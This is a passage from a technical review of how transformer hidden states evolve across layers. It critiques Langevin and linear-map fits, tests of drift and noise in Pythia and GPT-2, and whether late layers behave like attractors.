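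Only the noise can be described with few parameters, although Sarfati and colleagues emphasize how few the description needs. For the drift, specifying 1,024 perpendicular directions takes 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 numbers per layer, and the singular values add another 1,024. Over 24 layers, that comes to about 12.6 million numbers. This is far fewer than the model's 355 million weights, and keeping only 256 dimensions would reduce it further, but the drift would still require many measured values.

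### The Langevin and Fokker–Planck equations

The formulas so far predict states after whole layers. To get continuous paths, Sarfati and colleagues interpolate U and S between layers and write a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle that drifts while random collisions knock it about:

dh = A(t) h dt + √(a k e^(kt)) dW

A(t) = U′(t) U(t)ᵀ + U(t) G(t) U(t)ᵀ

U′ is the rate at which U changes, and G is a diagonal matrix of the growth rates σᵢ′/σᵢ. The first part of A rotates the cloud and the second part stretches it. W is a Wiener process, a continuous random path whose displacement over a duration Δ has variance Δ in every coordinate and doesn't depend on the earlier path. The term under the square root, a k e^(kt), is the rate at which the fitted variance a e^(kt) grows.

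The Langevin equation describes one path at a time. The corresponding Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probability density P(h, t) of the whole cloud changes:

∂P/∂t = −∇·[A(t) h P] + ½ a k e^(kt) ∇²P

The first term moves probability with the drift, and the second spreads it out. The equation contains no randomness because it describes how the distribution changes, rather than a particular path.

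A linear drift with this noise can't split a single bell-shaped cluster of states into two. The cluster stays bell-shaped, although the drift can pull apart groups that already differ.

### Simulations and controls

Solving the Fokker–Planck equation numerically is infeasible in 1,024 dimensions, since even a grid with ten points per axis would have 10^1024 cells. Sarfati and colleagues simulated the Langevin equation instead. They started from the real states after layer 12, generated ten random paths from each and compared the simulated clouds with the real ones at layers 13 to 16. Plotted along the first four singular vectors, the outlines nearly coincide. They expected some discrepancies because the result depends on how one interpolates between layers and there is no correct answer to compare with.

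The researchers ran controls that changed the input or the weights. A linear classifier separated random tokens from real text at every layer. It was trained on 70% of 14,000 paths and tested on the rest, so memorizing individual chunks would not have helped. The separation means that the measured U and S depend on the kind of text as well as the model, so a drift measured on *Walden* may need new values for other inputs, even with the same weights.

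The formula for the residuals did not hold in GPT-2 with random weights, where the paths run side by side. The variance of the residuals no longer depended on t+s alone, and their distribution was far from a bell curve. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was between 1 and 1.5, compared with 0 for a bell curve.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that training creates a specific type of transport through the layers. In a model with only layers 13 to 24 randomized, the paths stop after layer 12. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because scale alone may explain why the paths stop. Freshly initialized sublayers typically produce short outputs, and the twelve trained layers have already made the states long. Steps that visibly move a state away from its starting point in a fully random model would then hardly move it in the partly randomized one. Scaling up the random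 layers' outputs to the lengths they have in the trained model would show whether the direction of the steps matters too.

### Why the two clouds have to match

The overlap between predicted and true clouds looks like strong support for the linear map, but most of it is guaranteed. Applying the map to all the states at once gives

U(t+s) S(t+s) S(t)⁻¹ U(t)ᵀ · U(t) S(t) V(t)ᵀ = U(t+s) S(t+s) V(t)ᵀ

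because U(t)ᵀU(t) is the identity matrix. The true states are U(t+s) S(t+s) V(t+s)ᵀ. The two tables have the same orientation and extent, since the prediction takes both from the layer it is supposed to predict. They can differ only in V, the record of where each chunk sits.

V drops out of the cloud's second moments, which are the average products of pairs of coordinates and determine how far the cloud extends in every direction. Writing M̂ for the table of predicted states,

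M̂M̂ᵀ = U(t+s) S(t+s) V(t)ᵀV(t) S(t+s) U(t+s)ᵀ = U(t+s) S(t+s)² U(t+s)ᵀ

which is also what the true states give, because V(t)ᵀV(t) is the identity matrix at every layer. The second moments therefore match exactly, whatever the layers in between do to individual chunks.

For example, suppose four chunks have the states A = (3, 0), B = (−3, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1). The next layer swaps A with C and B with D. The cloud is unchanged, so the extrapolation predicts that nothing moves. All four predictions are off by 3.2, further than any state is from the origin, but a plot of the predicted and true clouds would show perfect agreement.

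Second moments do not determine the average state, but where the shared path dominates, the first column of V is nearly the same for every chunk at every layer, so the predicted average is also close to the true one. This similarity also weakens the classifier result. A linear classifier fitted by least squares uses only the averages and second moments of the two groups, so it would fail to separate them even if every individual prediction were wrong. Other linear classifiers can detect further differences, but they have much less information to use.

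The informative comparison is between V(t) and V(t+s). Let cᵢ be the dot product of their i-th columns. It is 1 if every chunk keeps its relative position along the i-th singular vector, and near 0 if the old positions say nothing about the new ones. Along that direction,

mean squared residual / mean squared coordinate = 2(1 − cᵢ)

With cᵢ = 0.9, the residual is 20% of the total. With cᵢ = 0.5 it is 100%, so the extrapolation does no better than predicting a coordinate of zero for every chunk. With cᵢ = 0, as in the example with four chunks, it is 200%. To tell which of these cases applies to GPT-2, one would have to divide the variance of the residuals by the cloud's mean square in the same direction.

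### Noise that depends on the prediction

The predicted cloud is already as wide as the true one, so adding independent noise makes it too wide. For example, when cᵢ = 0.8, the residual has 40% of the true mean square, so a simulation that adds independent noise of that size produces a cloud with 140% of the true mean square.

The real residuals leave the width unchanged because they depend on the prediction. Along every singular vector, the average product of prediction and residual is exactly minus half the mean squared residual, so chunks that the map places far out tend to end up further in than predicted. The usual way to add independent noise without increasing the width is to weaken the drift. For example, multiplying the predicted coordinate by 0.8 and adding independent noise with 36% of the true mean square gives a total of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 times the true mean square. The Langevin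 equation adds the noise but keeps the drift at full strength, so its total is greater than 1.

This would be hard to see in the simulations, because the plots show only the first four singular vectors, where the cloud is widest. Noise of equal size in all directions makes little difference there, but it could be much larger than the cloud's original width in the narrow directions. Checking the simulated width along, say, the 500th singular vector would be a much better test.

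The narrow directions also cast doubt on the claim that the noise is isotropic. Since cᵢ can't be less than −1, the mean squared residual along a singular vector can be at most four times the cloud's mean square there. The singular values span several orders of magnitude, so the residuals can have equal variance in all directions only if they are very small compared with the cloud's spread in most directions. The original coordinates don't reveal this, because each one mixes wide and narrow directions. For example, a flat cloud has equal variance along two axes that are both tilted by 45 degrees to its surface.

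### Noise that doesn't accumulate

In a Langevin equation, random displacements add up over time, so a prediction one layer ahead should have a much smaller error than one twenty layers ahead. The fitted formula gives both the same error if they end at the same layer. At s = 0, the prediction is the known state and its error must be zero, but the formula gives a variance of a e^(kt). The derivation of the Langevin equation drops this term, which is constant in s, and keeps only the growth in variance as s increases from zero.

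The missing term is large. Ignoring the stretching of earlier noise for the moment, the Langevin equation accumulates the following variance over one layer:

∫ a k e^(ku) du from t to t+1 = a e^(kt) (e^k − 1) ≈ 0.20 a e^(kt)

The fitted formula gives a e^(k(t+1)) ≈ 1.20 a e^(kt), which is six times as much. Uncertainty about a doesn't affect this ratio, because a cancels.

The drift also stretches noise that accumulated earlier, by an amount that depends on the direction. For illustration, the table assumes that this stretching increases the variance at the same rate k. It compares the resulting variances, with the fitted formula's variance set to 1.

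| Layers ahead | Fitted formula | Accumulated noise without stretching | Accumulated noise with stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.97 | 3.60 |

The Langevin equation produces too little noise at short range, with or without stretching. At long range, the noise approaches the fitted value without stretching but becomes too large with it. Neither version reproduces the measured pattern from which the researchers derived the equation.

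So it would be a mistake to read the residuals as diffusion, or a·k as the rate at which the model scatters its states. The formula's failure in the untrained model also doesn't show that this model lacks orderly transport. If noise accumulated, the variance of the residuals would depend on the starting layer as well as the destination, so a true diffusion would fail the same test.

### Where a constant error could come from

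Predicting one layer ahead is as hard as predicting twenty, which is odd. Each layer only adds an update to the state, so neighboring states on a path should be much more alike than distant ones. Part of the error may therefore come from the extrapolation rather than the model.

Singular vectors are only well defined when their singular values differ clearly. If two singular values are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane is equally valid, and if they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the data can rotate the pair. Suppose a layer leaves all states practically unchanged, but the decomposition returns a pair rotated by 45 degrees. The extrapolation matches the first vector before the layer with the first vector after it, and the second with the second, so it rotates every state by 45 degrees in that plane. The resulting error is 77% as long as the state's component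 in the plane.

GPT-2 medium has 1,024 singular values per layer. If they fall a thousandfold from the largest to the smallest, neighboring values differ by only 0.7% on average, so such mix-ups are likely. Sarfati and colleagues show that the first four singular vectors turn only slightly from one layer to the next, but this result doesn't cover the other 1,020.

Mix-ups of this kind could produce most of the reported statistics. If the positions in V(t) and V(t+s) are unrelated along most singular vectors, the mean squared residual along those vectors is twice the cloud's mean square at layer t+s. It depends only on the destination layer and grows as the cloud stretches. The average residual is still near zero as long as the map carries the shared path correctly. Each coordinate of the residual is a sum of contributions from many singular vectors, so the residuals are also likely to follow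 a bell curve.

The typical residual in GPT-2 medium grows by 9% per layer, which also roughly matches the growth of whole states. Heimersheim and Turner found that the states in GPT2-XL, which has twice as many layers, get 4.5% longer per layer, or about 9% per two layers. They measured a different model, and whole states rather than residuals, so this is only a hint that the residuals simply grow with the states.

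None of this proves that the extrapolation fails to track individual chunks. To test this, one could randomly reassign the states at layer t+s to different chunks and repeat the calculation. The predicted cloud would match as well as before, so only a clearly smaller residual for the correct assignment would show that the map predicts where a particular text goes. It would also be useful to compare the one-layer residual with the error of predicting no change, which doesn't depend on singular vectors.

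*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh) instead fits a drift with noise to the sequence of final-layer states at the ends of successive sentences. A single linear map from each state to the next accounts for about 51% of the variance, but the distribution of its residuals has several peaks. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore let the drift and noise switch among four regimes, which raises the variance explained to 68% on held-out paths.

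A linear drift may still describe depth paths well if one fits it to individual states instead of matching singular vectors by rank. But Quemy found that, in a reduced space of 16 components, a quadratic drift predicted his corpus-mean paths better than a linear one at every layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

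## Tests of the stochastic description

Sarfati and colleagues assumed a linear drift and noise of equal size in all directions. Quemy tested both assumptions on Pythia-160M, using his 25,268 average paths, one per vocabulary token. He fitted drift and noise separately for each layer on 80% of the paths, then predicted the steps of the other 20%. Unlike a comparison of whole clouds, this test penalizes a model that sends individual tokens to the wrong places.

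### Three ways to estimate the drift

Write z(l) for a path's 16 coordinates on the principal components. The model for each of the twelve transitions between layers is

z(l+1) = z(l) + a(z(l)) + ε

where a is the drift and ε is random noise with covariance D(z(l)). Both depend on the layer and the current position, but not on which token is there.

The affine estimate of the drift has 17 coefficients, including the offset, for each coordinate it predicts. The quadratic estimate adds the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates, for a total of 153. The nearest-neighbor estimate, which physicists call the Kramers–Moyal method, assumes no formula. It finds the 64 training states closest to a given point and uses the average of their steps as the drift and the covariance of those steps as D.

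The quadratic drift predicted held-out steps better than the affine drift at all twelve transitions, explaining a median of 83% of the variance compared with 69%. The nearest-neighbor drift was better than the affine drift at eleven transitions, but at only one with 64 components, because close neighbors are hard to find in a high-dimensional space. The quadratic drift was still better at all twelve with 64 components.

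Quemy also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the held-out steps, which depend on the noise as well as the drift. When only the affine model allowed noise to be correlated across coordinates, it assigned higher probabilities than the nearest-neighbor model at eight transitions. This is evidence against noise of equal size in all directions, at least for average paths. When both models allowed correlations, the nearest-neighbor model assigned higher probabilities every time. From layer 8 to layer 9, it did so even though its drift explained slightly less variance, so its advantage there must come from letting the noise vary with position. Averaging could produce some of that variation, because the paths of rare tokens are noisier and may lie in different parts of the cloud than those of common tokens.

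### Straight maps and bent clouds

The success of the quadratic drift doesn't show that the layers themselves act nonlinearly, because the 16 components leave out most of the state. Suppose every state has two coordinates with y = x², and a layer adds y to x. The layer is linear, but if only x is recorded, the step is x² and the drift looks quadratic. If the states had a Gaussian distribution instead, the best prediction of y from x would always be a straight-line function, so the same layer would look linear.

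Quemy checked for this effect by building an artificial flow. He fitted an affine map to the steps in all 768 dimensions, applied it to the real states, and added the residual of another token, chosen at random, as noise. This flow is affine at full width by construction, but in 16 dimensions the quadratic drift again performed best at all twelve transitions, with a margin 88% as large as in the real data. When he replaced the real cloud of states with a Gaussian one that had the same mean and covariance, the quadratic drift performed best at none of them. Most of the apparent nonlinearity in 16 dimensions therefore comes from the bent shape of the cloud. With 64 components, the artificial flow reproduced less than half of the margin.

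At full width, a quadratic drift would need almost 300,000 coefficients per coordinate, so Quemy used a neural network to look for structure the affine map had missed. For the average paths, the network raised the variance explained by only 1 to 3 percentage points. In a test with a known nonlinear term added, the network recovered 55% of that term. After correcting for this, he estimated that 3.4% of an average path's step is non-affine. For 64,000 individual states, the share ranged from 2% to 25% depending on the layer, with a median of 17%. These estimates will be too low if real nonlinearity is harder to detect than the added term.

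Nonlinearity only partly explains why the steps of individual states are hard to predict. At the least predictable transition, the affine map explained 45% of the variance, and the network never explained more than 15 percentage points beyond the affine map at any transition. Much of the rest presumably depends on earlier tokens. Balogh (2026) notes in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* that Pythia, unlike GPT-2, computes attention and the MLP in parallel. The token's own state before the layer therefore determines the MLP's output exactly, and any part of the step that this state doesn't determine must come from attention.

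### Linear maps between layers

Researchers fitted linear maps to transformer layers before anyone added noise to the maps. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) reports that such a map leaves 30% to 60% of the variance in BERT's feed-forward (MLP) contributions unexplained. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues predicted whole states instead in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear regression from the earlier state to the later one and compared it with leaving the state unchanged.

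In a GPT-2 with 48 layers, mapping an early state straight to the last layer gave the model's top prediction in 28% to 45% of cases. Up to layer 44, this was more than 20 percentage points better than using the unchanged state. Yom Din and colleagues used the maps to stop the computation early when the prediction seemed settled. At 95% of the original accuracy, their method saved a further 7.9% of GPT-2's layers compared with stopping on unchanged states. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) makes the maps smaller by passing the state through a bottleneck with 1% as many dimensions.

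Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow model to each layer of a deeper one. Layers at similar relative depths matched best. They concluded that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They defined a linearity score as the share of variance in the next layer's states that the best linear map explains, after centering both sets of states. The score was close to 1 in every decoder they tested. But the score can be high even if the map predicts nothing about the step. Suppose the steps are unrelated to the states and have a tenth of their standard deviation. Copying the state then explains 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%, of the variance. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the previous state and scored only the step, linearity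 fell markedly, and they suggest that short steps partly explain the high scores.

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted a single linear map to all the layers of Qwen2.5-3B for each of 57 exam subjects. They report an R² of about 0.99 for layers 3 to 33, but their R² compares the error with the length of the whole state, so a prediction that misses by a tenth of that length scores 0.99. They also compare the map with predicting no change, which is more informative. On five subjects, the map had an average relative error of 0.190, against 0.245 for predicting no change, so it captures some of the change between layers, but much less than one would expect from an R² of 0.99. A nonlinear method did worse than the linear one, but its smallest error was 0.64, far worse than predicting no change, so this result is better evidence about the method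 than about the layers.

Looking at individual MLPs avoids the problem that successive states are similar. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, calculated the best affine map from each MLP's input to its output. In Pythia-160M, this map explains from 45% of the variance in the second layer to 99% in the last, with large jumps between neighboring layers. GPT-2 small has the same width, depth and activation function but a very different profile, so training must determine much of how linear an MLP is.

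Whipp also found that a high score can rest on a single outlier coordinate. The third MLP of GPT-2 scores 99.6%, but the median coordinate of its output scores only 16%. Even a fairly good fit across most coordinates doesn't guarantee that the replacement is harmless. The affine map for Pythia's first MLP explains 92% of the variance overall and 89% for the median coordinate, yet using it in place of the MLP raised perplexity by 52. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and Balogh measured about 45 for the intact model on similar text.)

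Balogh replaced one MLP at a time in five layers of Pythia-160M, and perplexity rose by 9% to 118%. In GPT-2 medium, tokens that the replacement harmed in one set of Wikipedia articles were hardly more likely to be harmed in another, with a correlation of 0.04. In the same model, a classifier given only the contextual part of the state predicted the harm about as well as one given the full state, although neither did much better than chance.

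This supports Quemy's view that averaging over contexts makes his paths look so linear. The 3.4% therefore describes the averages well but is a poor guide to what a layer does to a particular text.

### Do states move toward denser regions?

A Langevin equation suggests a simple picture in which noise scatters the states and the drift pushes them back toward places where many states gather. If these two effects balance exactly, so that the cloud keeps its shape and nothing circulates, the drift is proportional to

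D(z) ∇log p(z)

where p is the density of states and ∇log p points in the direction in which log p rises fastest. (If D varies with position, the balance requires a further term.)

Quemy tested this relation without having to know D. If the noise acts in every direction, D is positive definite, which means that the dot product of any nonzero vector v with Dv is positive. The drift must therefore satisfy

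a(z) · ∇log p(z) > 0

at every state where the density changes. He estimated the density gradient from each token's 48 nearest neighbors and found a positive product for 48% of the held-out tokens. After pairing each drift with another token's gradient, he got 49%.

Useless gradient estimates could also produce this result. Quemy therefore ran the same procedure on artificial Gaussian clouds whose drift follows the density by construction. The noise was equal in all directions, unequal, or dependent on position. The product was positive for every token. The method can therefore detect such a drift, although gradients are probably easier to estimate in a smooth Gaussian cloud than in the bent cloud of real states.

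Movement that all tokens share could hide a tendency to move toward denser regions. At the median transition, this shared translation accounts for 76% of the squared length of the steps. When Quemy added a translation of this size to a control, the average cosine between the steps and the density gradient fell from 0.90 to 0.42. But after he removed the shared translation from the real steps, their average cosine with the gradient was still 0.02 below that of randomly paired steps.

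The test rules out the balanced picture, which was never very plausible for a cloud that changes from layer to layer. It also rules out some simpler motions relative to the moving center. Nearly every product would be positive if the states all contracted toward a single dense center, and negative if they all expanded away from it.

### Motion that no landscape can produce

The drift might still run downhill on some other landscape, called a potential, whose valleys don't match the dense regions. But not every drift has a potential. The drift (−y, x), for example, carries a state around in a circle, and a state that always moves downhill can't return to where it started. For a linear drift, the symmetric part of the matrix has a potential, while the antisymmetric part produces rotation.

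Quemy fitted the best cubic potential at each transition. Its gradient is quadratic, so he could compare it fairly with the unrestricted quadratic drift. The potential recovered 55% to 96% of the variance that the unrestricted drift explained, and the remaining 4% to 45% is the rotational share. The artificial flow that was affine at full width had a similar rotational share, 3% to 42%, so the rotation comes mostly from the linear part of the map.

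The size of the rotational share is uncertain. A flow with only the symmetric part of the full-width map can't rotate in 768 dimensions, but it still appeared to have a rotational share of 1% to 23% in 16 dimensions. The share also depends on how strongly the fit penalizes large coefficients in the potential. At the last transition, making the penalty a hundred times stronger raised the share from 4% to 19%. The order of the transitions, from least to most rotational, stayed the same.

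### Persistent differences in the noise

Quemy tested whether the fitted equation could generate whole paths by starting each held-out token at its real layer-0 state and applying the equation twelve times, drawing new noise at every layer. The simulated tokens were too close together. Their spread was 0.53 of the real spread in the middle of the network, 0.87 at the last layer before the final normalization, and about a quarter after the normalization.

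He then gave each simulated token the complete sequence of residuals from one real token, keeping the drift and the typical size of the noise unchanged. The simulated spread rose to between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real spread at the eleven layers before the final normalization, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 times for independent noise. After the normalization, it was still only 0.47 times the real spread.

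Even a weak correlation between residuals can have an effect of this size. If every pair among eleven equally large residuals has a correlation of 0.2, the spread of their sum is 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

Quemy concludes that the fitted noise contains each token's persistent identity, which the simulation wrongly draws afresh at every layer. The experiment is good evidence that a token's residuals are related across layers, but persistence alone can't explain why the original simulation's cloud was too narrow. Suppose every token starts at 0 and moves by its own fixed amount at every layer. After one layer, its position determines that amount, so a drift that depends only on position can predict all later steps. More generally, if the fitted equation gives the right distribution of next states from every current state, the simulated cloud has the right spread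 at every layer, even with fresh noise. The narrow cloud therefore means that the one-layer fit was inaccurate somewhere.

Local averaging is likely to misestimate the drift at the edge of the cloud, because most of an outer state's 64 nearest neighbors lie closer to the center. If the cloud expands, outer states move outward fastest, so averaging over more central neighbors underestimates their movement. Quemy considered whether repeated local averaging could shrink a cloud, but found that the same procedure made a stationary artificial cloud twice as wide as it should be. In a stationary cloud, though, the drift pulls outer states inward, and underestimating that pull makes the cloud wider. The control therefore doesn't exclude the possibility that averaging makes an expanding cloud too narrow.

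"Identity" may also include effects of the contexts in which a token appears. The path for a rare word averages over the same few positions at every layer, so anything unusual about those contexts persists along with the word. Splitting each token's occurrences in half and correlating the residuals of the two halves would separate the token's effect from that of its contexts.

### Rankings that survive all layers

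Quemy also looked for token properties that last from the first layer to the final one. Tokens largely keep their order when ranked by the angle between their state and the average direction of all states, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between layer 0 and layer 12. They also keep their order by local density, which he measured from the distance to the tenth-nearest token. Differences between tokens account for at least 79% of the variation in relative density, and changes across layers within the same token account for the rest.

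The order by vector length isn't preserved, with a rank correlation of −0.17 between the two ends. The order by participation ratio isn't preserved either. This ratio is 1 if a single coordinate makes up the whole state and 768 if all coordinates have equal magnitude. Its rank correlation is −0.59, but the order reverses only at the last layer. The learned scales of the final normalization could cause this reversal, because the recorded last state includes that normalization.

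The stable rankings may partly reflect word frequency. Averages for rare words have more sampling noise because they come from fewer occurrences, and this noise tends to push them away from the common direction and into emptier parts of the cloud. Each word has the same number of occurrences at every layer, so this effect would preserve the ranking even if nothing in the model did. Using equal numbers of occurrences for all tokens would remove the effect.

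### What a stochastic model is good for

*Homogenized Transformers* (2026) derives a drift with noise for attention-only networks with random weights. The noise comes from the random weights rather than from fitting error, and its effects accumulate over many layers. A trained model has fixed weights, so this derivation doesn't justify treating the residuals of a fit as diffusion.

The residuals can also matter for the output. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, predicted each state's next position with a map fitted to its nearest neighbors, then let the model continue from the predicted state. In four Pythia models, the average rank correlation between the map's error and the change in the model's output ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. This is a good reason not to dismiss the residuals as unimportant, but larger errors of any kind would tend to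 change the output more, so the result needs a comparison with random errors of the same size.

A stochastic model is therefore unsuitable for a particular text, because it replaces the influence of the context with a random draw. The linear shortcuts of Yom Din and colleagues are better suited to approximating individual predictions, and one can check how often they agree with the full model. A fitted linear map can also serve as a summary. Kayal and Dashti compared subjects by the main directions in each subject's fitted map, and a subject's nearest neighbor belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance.

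A stochastic model is more useful for describing many paths at once. It can show how well the current state predicts the next step at each layer, and how large and correlated the remaining differences are. It could also generate artificial clouds with little compute, but Quemy says his version doesn't yet work as a substitute for real paths.

The stochastic description may be most useful as a null model. Paths simulated with an accurate drift and independent noise at each layer would preserve how each state relates to the next but remove any further connection between distant layers. If real paths were straighter than the simulated ones, for example, the difference would have to come from information that persists across several layers but is missing from the current state as measured.

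## What it would take for late layers to act as an attractor

Quemy's density test counts against the simplest kind of attractor, in which every state moves toward a single dense center. Late layers could still be "attractor-like" in other ways, because the term can refer to at least five patterns, each of which needs its own measurement.

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Steps become small | Length of each step relative to the state, and the angle between successive states |
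| Different inputs approach one another | Distance between the states of different texts after each layer, and the angle between them after subtracting the average state |
| A displaced state returns to its former path | Distance between a text's original path and its path after a small change to one state |
| The predicted token stops changing | First layer from which the top token, decoded from the state, stays the same to the end |
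| All states approach a fixed set | Distance from the states of new texts to a set chosen in advance |

Small steps in late layers don't imply that the state is moving toward an attractor. In the idealized network that Figliolia and Millidge describe, relative speed keeps falling although nothing pulls the state anywhere.

A displaced state can return to its path even if the states for different texts never converge. Suppose each layer halves the state and adds a vector c that depends on the text, so that h(l+1) = 0.5h(l) + c. Any displacement shrinks by half at every layer, and the state settles at 2c. If c is (1, 0) for one text and (−1, 0) for another, the two states end up 4 apart, however close they started.

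The predicted token can stay the same while the state keeps moving, because later layers can change many scores without changing which one is highest. The layer at which the token seems to settle also depends on the decoding method. Lombardo and colleagues found that applying the unembedding directly to intermediate states rarely recovers the final token before the last phase, while their trained lens sometimes recovers it after only the first layer. A token that seems to settle late may therefore have settled earlier, in a form that direct unembedding does not recover.

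The claim that states converge to a fixed set is the easiest to satisfy by accident, since the final states of any collection of texts form a set that all of them reach. Avoiding this requires defining the set from some texts and checking whether the states of other texts, including displaced states, get closer to it.

### Distance and direction can disagree

Suppose two states of length 10 are 2 apart, and some layers later they have length 40 and are 4 apart. The distance between them has doubled, so they have diverged in absolute terms, but relative to their length it has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, and the angle between them has fallen from 11.5 to 5.7 degrees. The relative distance is closer to what the next sublayer receives, because normalization removes the growth in length.

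Dividing by length can also make states look more alike than they are. Suppose two texts have states of length 10 at right angles to each other, and a layer adds the same vector of length 30 to both, at right angles to each. Both states now have length √(10² + 30²) ≈ 31.6, and the cosine between them is

30² / (10² + 30²) = 0.9

The cosine was 0 before. It rose because the layer added the same vector to both states, which doesn't change their difference, so they are still √200 ≈ 14.1 apart. Relative to their length, the distance has fallen from 1.41 to 0.45. The layer has removed nothing that distinguishes the texts, and a later sublayer could recover the original contrast with weights that ignore the shared direction. Cosines between texts are therefore hard to interpret unless one first subtracts the average state over many texts.

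### Contraction and the Jacobian

A layer contracts the distance between two paths, a and b, if the ratio

|h_a(l+1) − h_b(l+1)| / |h_a(l) − h_b(l)|

is below 1. This ratio describes only one pair of states. To cover every small displacement of a state, one can use the layer's Jacobian J, the matrix of its local sensitivities. The entry in row i and column k is the change in output coordinate i per unit of change in input coordinate k. A small displacement δ becomes approximately Jδ after the layer. The largest singular value of J is the greatest factor by which it lengthens any displacement, so the layer contracts all small displacements if that value is below 1.

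For a sublayer that adds its output to the state, J = I + F, where I is the identity matrix and F is the Jacobian of the output. As Jaca and colleagues point out, the squared length of the displacement then becomes

|Jδ|² = |δ|² + 2 δ·Fδ + |Fδ|²

The displacement shrinks only if the middle term is negative and larger in magnitude than the last term, so the output has to change in a direction that opposes the displacement. If the output changes at right angles to the displacement, the displacement grows.

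In models that normalize the input of each sublayer, such as GPT-2 and Llama, a small displacement along the state h never shrinks. Making the state slightly longer leaves the sublayer's output unchanged, so Fh = 0 and Jh = h. The largest singular value of J is therefore at least 1, and no such sublayer can contract displacements in every direction. It can still reduce the angle between nearby states. One can test for this by comparing the part of the displacement perpendicular to the state, divided by the state's length, before and after the sublayer.

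Jaca and colleagues calculated Jacobians for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The largest singular value was above 1 for both the attention and the MLP in every layer. But these values leave out the normalization before each sublayer and the addition after it, so they don't show that the layers expand distances overall. Suppose an MLP responds to a displacement of its input with −5 times that displacement, and the normalization before it divides by 10. The MLP's output then changes by −0.5 times the original displacement, and adding this to the state halves the displacement. With +5 instead of −5, the displacement would grow by half. If the state were ten times longer, the displacement would shrink or grow by only 5%, so growing vector length limits how much a late layer can change distances unless its MLP becomes more sensitive.

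These Jacobians also don't show whether the states of different texts approach one another. The Jacobian for one token's state holds the states of earlier tokens fixed, but two texts usually differ in those as well. In the example with h(l+1) = 0.5h(l) + c, both singular values are 0.5, yet the two texts' states still end up 4 apart.

### Why eigenvalues are not enough

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that stays on the same line. If a single matrix acts again and again, every displacement eventually dies out when all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. A transformer applies a different Jacobian at each layer, so this rule doesn't hold. Consider two layers with the Jacobians

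A: (x, y) → (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y)

B: (x, y) → (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y)

Both eigenvalues of A and of B are 0.5. Applying A once to the displacement (0, 1) lengthens it from 1 to 2.1, although applying A ten times shrinks it to 0.04. Applying A, B, A, B over four layers instead lengthens the same displacement to 19.6.

The largest singular value of both A and B is 2.1, so either can expand a displacement. A large singular value at one layer doesn't guarantee growth over several, since the next layer may shrink the direction that the first one stretched. To measure growth over several layers, one has to multiply their Jacobians and calculate the singular values of the product.

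### Contraction over a finite number of layers

An attractor in the usual sense requires a long-run limit, which GPT-2 medium's states don't have because the model uses each of its 24 layers only once. A weaker claim that still makes sense is that the layers between two chosen points bring displaced states closer to the originals, given a set of starting states, a range of displacements and a measure of distance. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that displacements of up to 5% of the state's length at layer 18 shrink to less than half their relative size by layer 24. Even if that claim held, it would not show that further layers would keep shrinking the displacements.

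### Clustering under idealized attention

Attractors in the strict sense exist in a simplified mathematical model of attention that applies the same layer endlessly. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats the tokens of a text as particles that attract or repel one another. Its model has one attention head and no MLP or normalization. The tokens typically grow without limit, so most of the results concern rescaled tokens. The outcome depends on the value matrix V, which determines what a token passes on to others. If V is the identity, the rescaled tokens almost always cluster at the corners of a polytope, a many-sided solid. If V has a single, positive leading eigenvalue, they gather on at most three parallel planes.

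In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), the same researchers add normalization by keeping every token xᵢ on a sphere of radius 1. Each token moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

Here Pᵢ removes the part of the update that points along xᵢ. The parameter β controls how strongly attention favors similar tokens. In three or more dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement.

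The reason is easiest to see when all the tokens start in one hemisphere. The token furthest from the hemisphere's center can't move further out, because attention pulls it toward a weighted average of tokens that are all at least as close to the center. The region containing the tokens therefore never grows, and Geshkovski and colleagues prove that it shrinks to a point exponentially fast. Randomly placed tokens always start in one hemisphere if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

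In this theorem, the tokens of a single text converge to a common point that depends on their starting positions. The tokens of another text can converge to a different point, so the theorem doesn't imply that different texts approach one another.

More recently, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* that tokens converge to the same two opposite points for every text. These points are given by the leading eigenvector of V and its negative, so they depend on the weights and not on the text. In their model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT-2, and the weights can change with depth. But the proof requires V to be symmetric, to keep the same eigenvectors at every depth and to have a positive largest eigenvalue. They compare a token to a ball on a hill whose summit can move. If the summit stays in place,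 the ball rolls down one side or the other. If it moves back and forth quickly enough, the ball can stay in between.

### Why the theory doesn't predict a trained model's late layers

Even in the idealized model, clustering may take far more layers than a real network has. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes how tokens first form several clusters, which can then persist for a time that grows exponentially with β. He also gives an equation for the cosine ρ between any two of n tokens that start at right angles to one another:

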